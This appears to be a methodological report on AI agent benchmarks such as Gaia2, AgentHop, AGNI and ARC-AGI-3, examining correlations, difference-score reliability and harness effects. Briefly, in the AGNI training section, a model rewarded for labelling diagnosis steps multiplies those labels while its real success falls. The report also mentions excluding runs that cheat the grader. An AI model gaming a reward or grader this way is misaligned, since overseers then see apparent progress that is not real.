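(0.909 − 0.772 × 0.915) / √((1 − 0.772²) × (1 − 0.915²)) ≈ 0.79

An analyst who compared Adaptability and Noise only with Search would find that the two share a good deal beyond search skill, and might call what they share adaptability. The analyst would find almost no sign of this shared capacity in the same data after comparing them with Execution instead. A claim of discriminant validity therefore depends heavily on which other skill the analyst chooses for the comparison.

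Execution is a better score to hold fixed than Search. Search tasks involve reading many records and then sending one answer, while most Adaptability and Noise tasks also require the agent to change things on the phone. Holding Search fixed doesn't control for that shared demand. With Search fixed, Adaptability correlates at 0.94 with Execution and 0.79 with Noise, so skill at making changes correctly could account for much of the correlation with Noise.

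Using Execution as the only control may remove part of the capacity that the analyst is looking for, because a long execution task may also require some adaptation, for example when a search returns nothing or a tool rejects an input. Execution also predicts about 95% of the variance in Adaptability, so the partial correlation depends on the remaining 5%, some of which is random error. That error does not seem to be the reason the correlation is weak. The published standard errors imply reliabilities of about 0.98 for Adaptability, 0.97 for Noise and 0.99 for Execution, and correcting for them moves the partial correlation from 0.08 to about −0.03.

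Individual models show what remains after execution is taken into account:

| | Execution | Search | Adaptability | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 69.2 | 79.6 | 40.4 | 35.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9 | 59.8 | 38.1 | 27.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 39.8 | 36.2 | 31.2 | 17.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2 | 57.7 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| Grok-4 | 8.8 | 57.5 | 4.4 | 15.6 |

DeepSeek-v3.1 is on the leaderboard but not among the paper's 14 configurations. Its Execution score is almost the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but its Adaptability score is 13.7 points higher, about five times the standard error of the difference. So Adaptability measures something that Execution doesn't. But DeepSeek's Noise score is 3.1 points lower than Gemini's, so whatever helped it with replies like Kaida's did not also help it with faulty tools.

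A more informative measure would be how often agents handle the change after getting the first part right. If both models passed the first part of Adaptability tasks as often as they passed Execution tasks, DeepSeek handled about 78% of the changes it met, compared with 45% for Gemini. But the first part of an Adaptability task may be easier or harder than an Execution task. Meta makes the agents' step-by-step records available, so researchers could count the actual cases.

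### How much depends on Grok-4

Grok-4 is a clear outlier. Its Search score of 57.5% is close to those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, but it passed only 8.8% of Execution tasks and 4.4% of Adaptability tasks. *ARE* attributes this to specialisation, since Grok powers a product for in-depth research. Froger and colleagues also report that the service they used to run Grok-4 often returned empty responses, which made its results highly variable. Its standard errors are about the size expected from one attempt at each task, while those of most other models are consistent with three attempts.

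Removing Grok-4 raises Search's correlation with Adaptability from 0.77 to 0.90 and with Execution from 0.81 to 0.95. Much of the evidence that Search is a separate skill therefore comes from one model with a possibly faulty connection.

If a fifth of the Noise tasks are Search tasks and Grok-4 passed those at its usual rate for Search, they would contribute 11.5 of its 15.6 points on Noise. Grok-4 could therefore score much higher on Noise than on Adaptability without being unusually good at handling faults.

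The table below repeats the calculations with different sets of models. The last row keeps only the highest-scoring configuration of each model.

| Models included | Adaptability with Noise | Execution held fixed | Search held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 configurations | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.79 |
| Without Grok-4 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| With two DeepSeek entries from the leaderboard | 0.87 | −0.14 | 0.78 |
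| One configuration per model (10) | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.79 |

The contrast between the two comparison skills appears in every row, though it is smaller without Grok-4. The value with Execution fixed stays near zero but changes sign when the DeepSeek entries are added, so its exact size means little.

### One method, and shared tasks

All these scores come from the same simulated phone, harness and verifier, with the same language model judging the wording of messages. Their correlations therefore form only one part of Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix, a single monomethod block. No second method measures adaptability, so there is no validity diagonal (the correlations between different methods of measuring the same trait), and the 0.91 is not evidence that different methods agree.

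The shared tasks weaken the evidence further. If a model is good at a particular Adaptability, Execution or Search task for some incidental reason, such as handling calendar entries well, it may gain points on both the original and the Noise version. This overlap can raise each category's correlation with Noise, and the published totals do not show by how much.

A shared method can also distort the scores of particular models. The harness allows one tool call per step and then discards the model's intermediate reasoning, which Froger and colleagues acknowledge may not suit models such as GPT-5 and Claude. They compared this setup with one that allows several calls at once. With several calls allowed, Execution scores changed by between -6.3 points (Llama 4 Maverick) and +3.0 points (GPT-5 at minimal reasoning), and the order of the tested models stayed the same. They ran this check on Execution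 and Time but not on Adaptability.

A model's Time score can depend heavily on its speed. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort passed none of the Time tasks in the default mode, where its long reasoning used up the available time, but it passed 34.4% when the researchers made every action take one simulated second. Time's low correlation with Adaptability could therefore come largely from differences in speed, so it is not strong evidence that the two scores measure different abilities.

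### Fourteen rows, fewer independent models

Even a perfect set of tasks would leave the correlations uncertain, because 14 configurations are a small sample. A common way to estimate this uncertainty uses Fisher's transformation, which stretches the scale of correlations so that the error is roughly the same at every value:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with standard error 1 / √(n − 3)

Here n is the number of models. Converting the endpoints z ± 1.96 standard errors back into correlations gives an approximate 95% interval. For a partial correlation with one skill held fixed, the standard error is 1 / √(n − 4).

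The interval for the correlation between Adaptability and Execution is 0.93 to 0.99, and for Adaptability and Noise it is 0.73 to 0.97. With Execution held fixed, the partial correlation between Adaptability and Noise is 0.08, with an interval of −0.49 to 0.61, so the data are compatible with a substantial link between the two. With Search held fixed, the partial correlation is 0.79, and its interval of 0.42 to 0.93 overlaps the one with Execution fixed.

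All these intervals are calculated as if the 14 rows were independent, but the rows include three settings of GPT-5, two of Claude 4 Sonnet and two of Qwen3-235B. Settings of the same model share most of their training, so the true uncertainty is larger than the intervals show. With only one configuration per model, the interval for the partial correlation that holds Execution fixed widens to between −0.60 and 0.72. The ten remaining models may still not be independent, since three are from OpenAI and two are from Meta.

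Including the related rows can also change whether a difference passes a conventional test. Williams's test compares two correlations that share a variable and come from the same models. For Adaptability's correlations with Execution and Noise, it gives a p-value of about 0.02 with all 14 rows, so a difference this large would be unlikely if the true correlations were equal. With one row per model, the correlations hardly change, but the p-value rises to about 0.053, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

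Researchers who predict benchmark scores face the same problem, because a model's score is easier to predict from the scores of closely related models. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026), a study of which benchmarks best predict the rest, includes a test that holds out each family of related models in turn. Gaia2 has too few families for this to work well, but recalculating a correlation with one family left out at a time would show whether it depends on one developer's models.

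Running each model more often would make its score more precise, but it would not solve the problem, because the number of models limits these intervals.

### AgentHop's claim to measure something distinct

*AgentHop* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for searching scientific papers, shows how easily small samples can suggest discriminant validity. It tested 19 models on 1,011 multiple-choice questions about computer science research. The agent starts with one paper and has to follow citations and read sections of other papers to find the answer. It can use at most 20 turns, 200,000 tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) and 30 points, and each section it reads uses five points.

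Park and colleagues used rank correlations to compare AgentHop accuracy with published scores on seven other benchmarks. Five of the seven correlations were between 0.67 and 0.73, including 0.70 across 15 models with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks in a text terminal. The correlation with BrowseComp, which tests finding information on the web, was only 0.38 across 10 models. They took the lower correlations with BrowseComp and a software engineering benchmark as confirmation that AgentHop measures a distinct competence and is not a proxy for general ability.

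The samples are too small to support this. Fisher's method, which is only approximate for rank correlations, gives these intervals:

| Compared with AgentHop | Models | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 15 | 0.70 | 0.29 to 0.89 |
| BrowseComp | 10 | 0.38 | −0.33 to 0.81 |

The BrowseComp interval contains 0.70, and the Terminal-Bench interval contains 0.38. Part of the contrast also comes from Gemini 3 Pro, which had the highest AgentHop accuracy but ranked ninth of the ten models on BrowseComp. Without it, the BrowseComp correlation, recalculated from the published scores, rises to 0.80. Terminal-Bench correlates with AgentHop at 0.87 for the same nine models, so most of the difference disappears. Some of the outside scores are also substitutes from closely related models.

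Another problem with the interpretation is that Park and colleagues' own comparison of benchmarks lists search, synthesis and tool use as abilities that both AgentHop and BrowseComp test. If the low correlation with BrowseComp were real, it would count against convergent validity. AgentHop's highest correlation, 0.73, is with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that requires no searching.

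AgentHop's questions are highly consistent with one another, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.997 (a reliability estimate that reaches 1 when all the questions rank models the same way). In three repeated runs, the standard deviation of accuracy was below 1 percentage point for two models and about 3 points for a third. AgentHop's scores are therefore fairly dependable, but this does little to narrow the intervals, which are wide because there are few models.

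A rough calculation gives the number of models needed. On Fisher's scale, correlations of 0.7 and 0.4 are 0.867 and 0.424, a difference of about 0.444. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, using two independent samples, the number of models in each is

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) / 0.444)² + 3 ≈ 83

Using the same models for both correlations would usually lower the number, because a model that is unusual on AgentHop affects both correlations. Including several versions of one model would raise it again.

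## Terminal tasks with a hidden change

Every Adaptability task in Gaia2 includes a change, so a model's result cannot be compared with its result on the same task without one. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using pairs of tasks. Its program, AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), takes a task that agents can complete in a text terminal and alters something about the computer that successful agents had taken for granted. The instructions stay the same, so agents are not told about the change. An agent's adaptation gap is its success rate on the original tasks minus its success rate on the changed ones.

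### How AGNI breaks an assumption

Suppose a task requires a file in a folder called /workspace. A successful agent writes the file without checking that the folder is writable. AGNI makes the folder read-only, so the agent's usual command fails, even when repeated. An agent that works out the cause can restore write access and finish the task.

The language model GPT-5.5 does the work at each stage:

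1. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times. AGNI drops the task if all eight attempts fail.
2. GPT-5.5 reads these attempts and a reference solution, then lists the assumptions they rely on that the instructions do not guarantee, such as a writable folder.
3. It proposes changes that would each break one assumption. A change can affect what the agent sees, which commands it has, what it is allowed to do, or how commands behave.
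4. It alters the computer's setup to make the change and writes a new reference solution. The goal and the grading criteria stay the same.
5. AGNI runs both reference solutions on the changed task. The old one must fail and the new one must succeed.
6. GPT-5.5 attempts the changed task eight times without being told about the change. At least one attempt must succeed, every success must include a genuine response to the change, and no attempt may cheat the grader.

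Some changes produce no error message. In one task, the agent counts the log lines that contain words such as ERROR. AGNI stores the same logs in a different text encoding, so an ordinary search returns zero. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini treated the zeros as suspicious, inspected the raw bytes and decoded the files before counting. In another, GPT-5.5 also treated the zeros as suspicious, but it repeated the same kind of search and reported the zeros anyway.

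The changes were mostly relevant even to models that work differently from GPT-5.5, whose runs supplied the assumptions. Across seven models and three sets of tasks, agents used the altered part of the system in 91% to 99% of runs on changed tasks. No model avoided it in more than 2.7% of its successful runs.

### Seven models on three task sets

The evaluation used 140 pairs of tasks from Endless Terminals (a large collection of generated tasks), 118 pairs from TB-Lite and 87 pairs from Terminal-Bench 2 (TB-2). Each model attempted every task five times in the same harness, with at most 32 turns per attempt. In the table, base success is the percentage of successful attempts on the original tasks, and novel success is the percentage on the changed ones.

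| | Endless Terminals: base | Novel | TB-Lite: base | Novel | TB-2: base | Novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 | 74.5 | 93.2 | 71.7 | 88.8 | 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 | 61.9 | 65.0 | 39.5 | 75.9 | 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 | 74.7 | 83.6 | 58.3 | 73.8 | 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 | 74.2 | 70.2 | 49.3 | 66.0 | 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 | 29.4 | 52.7 | 17.6 | 28.0 | 13.3 |
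| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 | 35.5 | 48.3 | 16.6 | 40.0 | 16.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 | 23.6 | 32.4 | 10.3 | 21.1 | 6.9 |

Every model did worse on the changed tasks in every set. The average gap was 30.7 points on Endless Terminals, 26.0 on TB-Lite and 16.5 on TB-2.

The models' ranking also changed. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini came second on the original tasks but fourth on the changed ones, about 12 points behind DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 13 behind Kimi-2.6. GPT-OSS-120B fell behind Grok-4.20. Singh and colleagues conclude that success in a familiar environment can overstate an agent's ability to adapt. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026), a test of scientific agents, includes a similar case. GPT-5.6 was slightly more accurate than GPT-5.5 on undisturbed tasks (96.4% against 94.8%), but its accuracy fell further than GPT-5.5's, by 31.1 points, when the tasks contained an invalid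 premise.

The reversals in AGNI are less impressive than they first appear. On TB-Lite, the seven models finished in the same order on the original and changed tasks. If GPT-5.4-mini is left out, the order is also unchanged on TB-2, and only two pairs of neighbouring models swap places on Endless Terminals. One pair is GPT-5.5 and Kimi-2.6, which are 0.2 points apart on the changed tasks. The other is GPT-OSS-120B and Grok-4.20. Singh and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-120B at its default reasoning effort, but at high effort its novel success rises from 29.4% to 35.3%, almost level with Grok-4.20's 35.5%.

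Most of the evidence comes from GPT-5.4-mini, and the selection of tasks may have affected its results. Singh and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini and a weaker model, Ministral-14B, to estimate how difficult each pair was and how much difficulty the change added, and they sampled across combinations of these levels. This may have given extra weight to changes that GPT-5.4-mini handles badly. The selection favours GPT-5.5, because AGNI discards any change that GPT-5.5 fails to overcome in eight attempts, even if another model could overcome it.

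### What disclosure recovers

In a third version of each task, the instructions describe the exact change but don't suggest how to deal with it. The share of the gap that this disclosure recovers is

(disclosed success − novel success) / (base success − novel success)

For example, a model that succeeds on 90% of the original tasks, 60% of the changed tasks and 80% when the change is disclosed recovers 20 of the 30 points it lost, or two thirds. On Endless Terminals, the seven models recovered 71.7% of the gap on average, ranging from 59.2% to 82.1%. Most of the lost success was therefore due to agents not knowing about the change, and the rest to agents failing to act correctly once they knew.

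GPT-5.5 labelled each step of the runs on the changed Endless Terminals tasks. By its labels, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognised that something was wrong in about 80% of runs. GPT-5.5 found the cause in 78.5% of runs and successfully revised its approach in 77.5%. Grok-4.20 found the cause in only 55.3% and revised its approach in 47.1%, so its largest drop was between noticing the problem and finding the cause. With disclosure, an agent no longer has to notice that something has changed or work out what it is.

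### The verdict depends on the score

An analyst could score AGNI's results in at least three ways: by novel success, by the adaptation gap, or by proportional loss, which is the gap divided by base success. Grok-4.20 lost 23.4 of its 40.0 points on TB-2, a proportional loss of 59%. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead measure the proportion of success retained. They divide success under a disturbance by ordinary success and cap the result at 1, and they intend their measures to be independent of a model's raw accuracy.

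If AGNI measures a distinct capacity to adapt, a score's values on the three task sets should correlate more strongly with one another than with base success. The Spearman correlations below are this report's own calculations from the published success rates, and they use only the models' ranks. A negative correlation with base success means that models with higher base success tend to lose less. The absolute value shows the strength of the relation.

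| Score | With itself on another set | With base success on the same set | With base success on another set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel success | 0.93 to 0.96 | 0.79 to 1.00 | 0.82 to 0.96 |
| Adaptation gap | 0.57 to 0.79 | −0.29 to −0.57 | −0.29 to −0.75 |
| Proportional loss | 0.82 to 0.93 | −0.64 to −0.93 | −0.68 to −1.00 |

Novel success on one task set correlates with novel success on another at 0.95 on average, but base success predicts it almost as well, at 0.89, so there is little sign of a separate capacity. The gap shows better discriminant validity, with an average correlation of 0.69 across sets and a strength of 0.49 with base success elsewhere, but it is the least consistent of the three scores. For proportional loss, the figures are 0.88 and 0.85, so it is almost indistinguishable from ordinary skill.

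On Endless Terminals, the gap and the proportional loss lead to similar conclusions, since they correlate with base success at −0.57 and −0.64. On TB-2 the correlations are −0.29 and −0.86, so an analyst using the gap could report that adaptation is largely separate from ordinary skill, while one using the proportional loss could report that the two are nearly the same.

On TB-2, GPT-5.4-mini lost 29.3 of its 75.9 points and Mistral-Large-3 lost 14.3 of its 21.1. Mistral-Large-3 adapts better as measured by the gap in points, but it lost a larger share of its successes (68%, compared with 39% for GPT-5.4-mini).

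These correlations are also fragile. With seven models, the correlation of −0.57 has an approximate 95% interval of −0.93 to 0.32. Removing GPT-5.4-mini changes the gap's correlation with base success on TB-2 from −0.29 to −0.71, so the apparent separation there depends on one model.

Even the high agreement across task sets is evidence more of reliability than of convergent validity, because all three sets use a terminal, the same harness and changes that GPT-5.5 generated. This agreement does not show whether AGNI's results would agree with those of ToolMaze or ScrambleToolBench.

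*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) also finds a close link with ordinary performance, for a simpler kind of change. Nine models answered questions from six datasets under 24 conditions, such as rewordings and added noise. A model counted as robust on a question if it gave the same answer every time. Performance explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness. In AGNI, base success explains 84% of the variance in novel success on Endless Terminals, 95% on TB-Lite and 93% on TB-2.

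However, the 92.4% comes from pooling easy and hard datasets, so much of it may reflect differences between datasets. Models with similar performance can still differ in how consistently they answer. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, two models performed within one point of each other, but one gave consistent answers to 78% of questions and the other to 56%. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also caution that their conclusions may not extend to agents that use tools.

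### Why gaps are hard to correlate

The gap looks like the natural measure of adaptation because it subtracts ordinary skill. But the subtraction removes much of the real difference between models and keeps the random error in both scores. Mohiyeddini (2026), in *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research*, gives the standard formula for the reliability of a difference between two equally variable scores with unrelated errors. It can be written as

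reliability of the difference = (mean reliability − r_xy) / (1 − r_xy)

Here r_xy is the observed correlation between the two scores. If both scores have a reliability of 0.95 and correlate at 0.90, the difference has a reliability of (0.95 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0.50. Half of the variance in the difference would be random error, even though each score is very reliable. If the two scores correlated at only 0.50, the reliability of the difference would be 0.90.

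Psychologists have observed this loss in practice. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, tested students twice, three weeks apart, on tasks including the flanker task, in which a person reports the direction of a central arrow while the arrows around it point the same way or the opposite way. Nearly everyone is slower when the arrows conflict. Reaction times had reliabilities of 0.74 without conflict and 0.66 with it, but the difference between the two times had a reliability of only 0.40. Much of the stable variation was in people's overall speed, which the subtraction removed.

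A change that harms every model to a similar degree creates the same problem. *Beyond classical metrics* explains, for psychophysiological measurements, that a difference score can have near-zero reliability even with a perfect instrument if everyone changes by the same amount. The average loss would then be well established, but the losses would not differ between models and so could not correlate with anything.

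A rough calculation of this effect for AGNI counts only random variation between runs, not the further error that a new sample of tasks would add. It treats all runs as independent, so the error variance of a success rate *p* over *n* runs is at most *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Base and novel success then both have reliabilities of about 0.99 on every task set. The reliability of the gap is about 0.97 on Endless Terminals, 0.78 on TB-Lite and 0.84 on TB-2. It is lowest on TB-Lite because the seven gaps there are the most alike, ranging from 20.8 to 35.1 points. AGNI's gaps are therefore much more reliable than in the example above, and random error explains only some of their weaker agreement across sets.

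#### Floors and ceilings

A weak model also has fewer points to lose. Grok-4.20's gap on TB-2 is 23.4 points, which is more than Mistral-Large-3's base success of 21.1, so Mistral-Large-3 would have had a smaller gap even if it had failed every changed task. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a similar floor in a test with cosmetic changes to the environment. The share of tasks that Claude completed in all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%, while Kimi's barely changed, from 35.7% to 35.5%. The paper attributes Kimi's result to its low starting point. Kimi might also be less sensitive to cosmetic changes, and these figures cannot separate the two explanations.

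Dividing by base success reduces the floor problem, but when base success is low, a small error in it has a large effect on the proportional loss. If Mistral-Large-3's base success on TB-2 were 3 points lower and its novel success unchanged, its proportional loss would fall from 68% to 62%. The same change for GPT-5.5 would reduce its loss from 10% to 7%.

The upper end of the scale matters too. Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022), in *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, examined the problem in studies of stroke patients, where researchers often relate a patient's starting impairment to the later change. The correlation between a starting value and the change from it depends partly on how widely the two sets of scores are spread. For the adaptation gap, their formula becomes

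r(base, gap) = (s_base − r × s_novel) / s_gap

where *s* is the standard deviation across models and *r* is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between base and novel success. If the two were unrelated and equally spread, base success would still correlate with the gap at 0.71, simply because base success is part of the gap.

On Endless Terminals, four of the seven models have base success above 89%, which leaves little room for them to differ. The standard deviation is 12.5 points for base success, 23.1 for novel success, and 12.6 for the gap. With *r* at 0.918, the formula gives a Pearson correlation of −0.69 between base success and the gap. On TB-2, where the original tasks are harder, the standard deviations for base and novel success are 26.3 and 27.8, and the correlation is −0.08. These figures differ from the rank correlations above because they are Pearson correlations. The contrast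 between the two task sets may therefore be partly due to how easy the original tasks are, even if the models adapt in the same way on both.

Comparing models with nearly equal base success avoids much of this difficulty, because all three scores then rank the models in the same order. GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi-2.6 are about 2 points apart on the original tasks in Endless Terminals and TB-2. GPT-5.4-mini lost 32.6 points on Endless Terminals and 29.3 on TB-2, while Kimi-2.6 lost 18.0 and 12.4. This is AGNI's best evidence from existing models that adaptation involves more than ordinary success, although the way the pairs were selected may have exaggerated the difference.

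### Training on changed tasks

Singh and colleagues also tested whether training can improve novel success without improving base success. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. One version practised on 8,000 ordinary tasks from Endless Terminals. For another, they replaced half of those tasks with changed versions made by AGNI. A "paired" version practised on 4,000 tasks in both their original and changed forms. None of the training tasks appeared in the evaluation.

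The last column is calculated from the published results, which are for Endless Terminals.

| Training | Base success | Novel success | Gap | Proportional loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 points | 80% |
| Ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 points | 80% |
| Half changed tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 points | 51% |
| Half changed tasks, paired | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 points | 51% |

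Compared with ordinary training, practice on changed tasks raised novel success from 11.1% to 27.6%, while base success stayed near 56%. Across the seven existing models, base and novel success are correlated, perhaps because developers improve many skills at once. This experiment instead altered one part of the training, and almost only novel success changed. That would be hard to explain if novel success were just base success on harder tasks.

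The choice of score matters here as well. Ordinary training slightly raised novel success and left the proportional loss unchanged, but it widened the gap from 29.2 to 45.8 points, which could be mistaken for a loss of adaptability. The gap is also almost the same for the untrained model and the one trained on changed tasks, even though the trained model succeeded on nearly four times as many changed tasks.

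Novel success can rise without practice on changed tasks. Training on ordinary tasks alone raised it to 26.3% with ECHO, a method that also teaches the model to predict the terminal's output. Base success rose too, to 68.7%, so this result doesn't separate the two abilities.

Rewarding behaviour that looks adaptive worked less well. In a further experiment, Qwen3-8B had to label the purpose of each command, for example as diagnosis or revision. When rewarded only for completing tasks, it reached 37.9% novel success. Singh and colleagues then added a reward for trying new fixes after a failure and a labelled diagnosis or revision. The share of failures followed by such a label within two commands rose from 31.5% to 88.2%, but novel success fell to 25.1%. A test that counted these labels would have shown a large gain in adaptability.

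The main reason to doubt the training result is that GPT-5.5 designed the changes for both training and evaluation. The trained model may have learned to expect the kinds of change AGNI often makes, such as altered permissions or a replaced command, without getting better at handling unfamiliar changes in general. The benefit was small on TB-Lite, where novel success rose from 2.7% after ordinary training to 4.1% after training on changed tasks and 5.0% in the paired version. The pattern was similar for a larger model, Qwen3-14B. Paired training raised its novel success from 24.6% to 35.5% on Endless Terminals, but only from 2.9% to 5.5% on TB-Lite.

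Researchers could address this doubt by running the trained models on a test with a different source of changes. If practice on AGNI's tasks also improved recovery from ToolMaze's tool failures, while ordinary success in ToolMaze stayed the same, the two tests would probably be measuring some of the same ability to adapt. This experiment would need only a few trained versions of one model, while a correlation requires dozens of independent models.

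## ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of the harness

Singh and colleagues ran all seven models in one harness, so AGNI's results cannot show how much a score depends on the harness. Several models have played ARC-AGI-3's games with two harnesses, which makes that comparison possible. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other.

### Games without stated rules or goals

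*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) presents 135 puzzle games without instructions. The agent sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. It learns from the prompt only that it is playing a game and should win, so it has to work out by trial and error what the keys do and what counts as winning. Nothing moves until the agent acts, so slow reasoning carries no penalty.

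Each game in ARC-AGI-3 has several levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned in the earlier ones. An agent that forgets those lessons has to learn them again. Unlike in AdaExploreBench, the rules do not change without notice.

The Foundation, usually called ARC Prize, tried each candidate game on ten members of the public and considered it for inclusion only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the testers who completed it. An agent's score for a level is

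(human baseline / agent's actions)²

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore gets 25% for the level, and one that fails the level gets 0%. Later levels count for more. In the invented game below, the agent finishes four of five levels.

| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2 |
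| 3 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 3 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 4 |
| 5 | 40 | Not completed | 0% | 5 |

The weighted total is 1 + 2 + 0.75 + 1 = 4.75 out of 15, or about 32%. If the agent had matched the baseline on levels 3 and 4, it would have scored 10 out of 15, or 67%, while still failing level 5. So an agent can double its score by wasting fewer moves, without solving any more levels. Only moves in the game count as actions, not reasoning or tool calls, so a harness can raise an agent's score by helping it think between moves.

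A score of 100% is well above what an ordinary player achieves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Until April 2026, the baseline was the second-best tester's result, which was even stricter. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that under that baseline, one unlucky early choice could dominate a player's score.

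### What each harness keeps

ARC Prize has published 25 of the games. It keeps 55 "semi-private" ones for testing commercial models and another 55 for its yearly contest. Scores on the public games are weaker evidence, because developers can study those games in advance. To show this, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on all 25 by replaying human moves. There is also no simple way to convert a public score into a semi-private one, because the technical report describes the public games as easier than the semi-private set, while ARC Prize's testing policy describes them as harder.

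The harnesses differ in what they preserve from one move to the next. As ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains, the Standard harness carries forward the notes a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's developer. It preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form outsiders cannot read, and compacts long conversations so the model can keep using earlier work.

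Suppose an agent presses a key beside a red block, nothing happens, and the agent reasons that red blocks may open only from above. With the Standard harness, the agent has that idea at its next move only if it wrote it in its notes, whereas the adapter keeps the idea available even without a note.

OpenAI had drawn attention to this difference in July 2026, after its GPT-5.6 Sol model received an official score of 7.8%. At the time, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could see a list of recent moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. OpenAI turned on two settings, one that retained the reasoning and one that compacted long conversations instead of cutting them off. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about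 a sixth as much output.

OpenAI ran that comparison on its own model, but ARC Prize's later tests on the semi-private games also show that the harness has a large effect. The table combines ARC Prize's September results with those it released on 4 December 2026, as reported by Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*. For GPT-6 Astra, it shows results from the best reasoning setting in each harness.

| | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
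|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported | |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 points |

The harness affected GPT-6 Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", compared with 62.7% at maximum effort in the Standard harness. Constantin also describes a widely repeated comparison between GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which used different harnesses. Of that 92-point difference, 55 points remain when both models use the Standard harness, and the other 37 come from changing GPT-6 Astra's harness.

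NVIDIA (2026) reported a still larger effect for Claude Opus 5. It gives a baseline of 30% for the model alone and 100% on the public games, with all 183 levels completed, when the model runs inside AVO, an agent system built for long tasks. AVO adds much more than preserved reasoning, including lasting memory, tools for writing and running code, and a supervisor that can step in when progress stalls. The result shows how much software can add to a model, but because the games were public, it is weaker evidence of how well the system would handle unfamiliar games.

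### The harness as a method

In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the harness is part of the method. The two columns of ARC Prize's results show one construct measured by two methods. These methods are far from independent because they use the same games and scoring formula. A multitrait-multimethod matrix would also need a second construct. For example, researchers could run a set of models on ARC-AGI-3 and a document search test, using both harnesses for each.

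A harness that gave every model the same number of extra points would not affect any correlation. Correlations change when some models benefit more than others. To see how, suppose that a model's score is the sum of its skill and its fit with the harness. Suppose also that the two vary equally across models, that they are unrelated, and that there is no random error. The correlation between two tests would then be:

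| | Same harness | Harnesses with unrelated effects |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests measure the same skill | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| The tests measure unrelated skills | 0.50 | 0 |

Suppose half of the variance in each test's scores comes from the skill it measures and half from how well each model fits the harness. If two tests measure unrelated skills but share a harness, their scores correlate at 0.50 only because of the harness. If they measure the same skill in unrelated harnesses, their scores also correlate at 0.50, though they would correlate perfectly in a shared harness. An analyst who finds a correlation of 0.50 cannot tell these cases apart without knowing which harnesses the tests used and how the models score in other harnesses.

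The first case could easily arise with existing tests. Gaia2's harness discards a model's intermediate reasoning after each step, as ARC-AGI-3's did in July. A model that depends heavily on its earlier reasoning would lose points on both tests. If other models lost less, the two tests' scores would agree more closely, and the agreement could look like evidence of a general capacity to adapt.

The second case could arise when each developer chooses its own harness. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 10.9 points when both use the Standard harness. If one test used the Standard harness for both models and another let only OpenAI use its adapter, the two tests could rank the models in opposite orders even though they measure the same skill.

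The published gains from the adapter range from 29.7 points for GPT-6.2 Astra to 47.7 for Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini started furthest from the 100% limit, and all three models finished within 2.5 points of one another, so we can't tell from these figures whether Gemini gained more because it works better with the adapter or because it had more room to improve.

### Contamination or part of the agent

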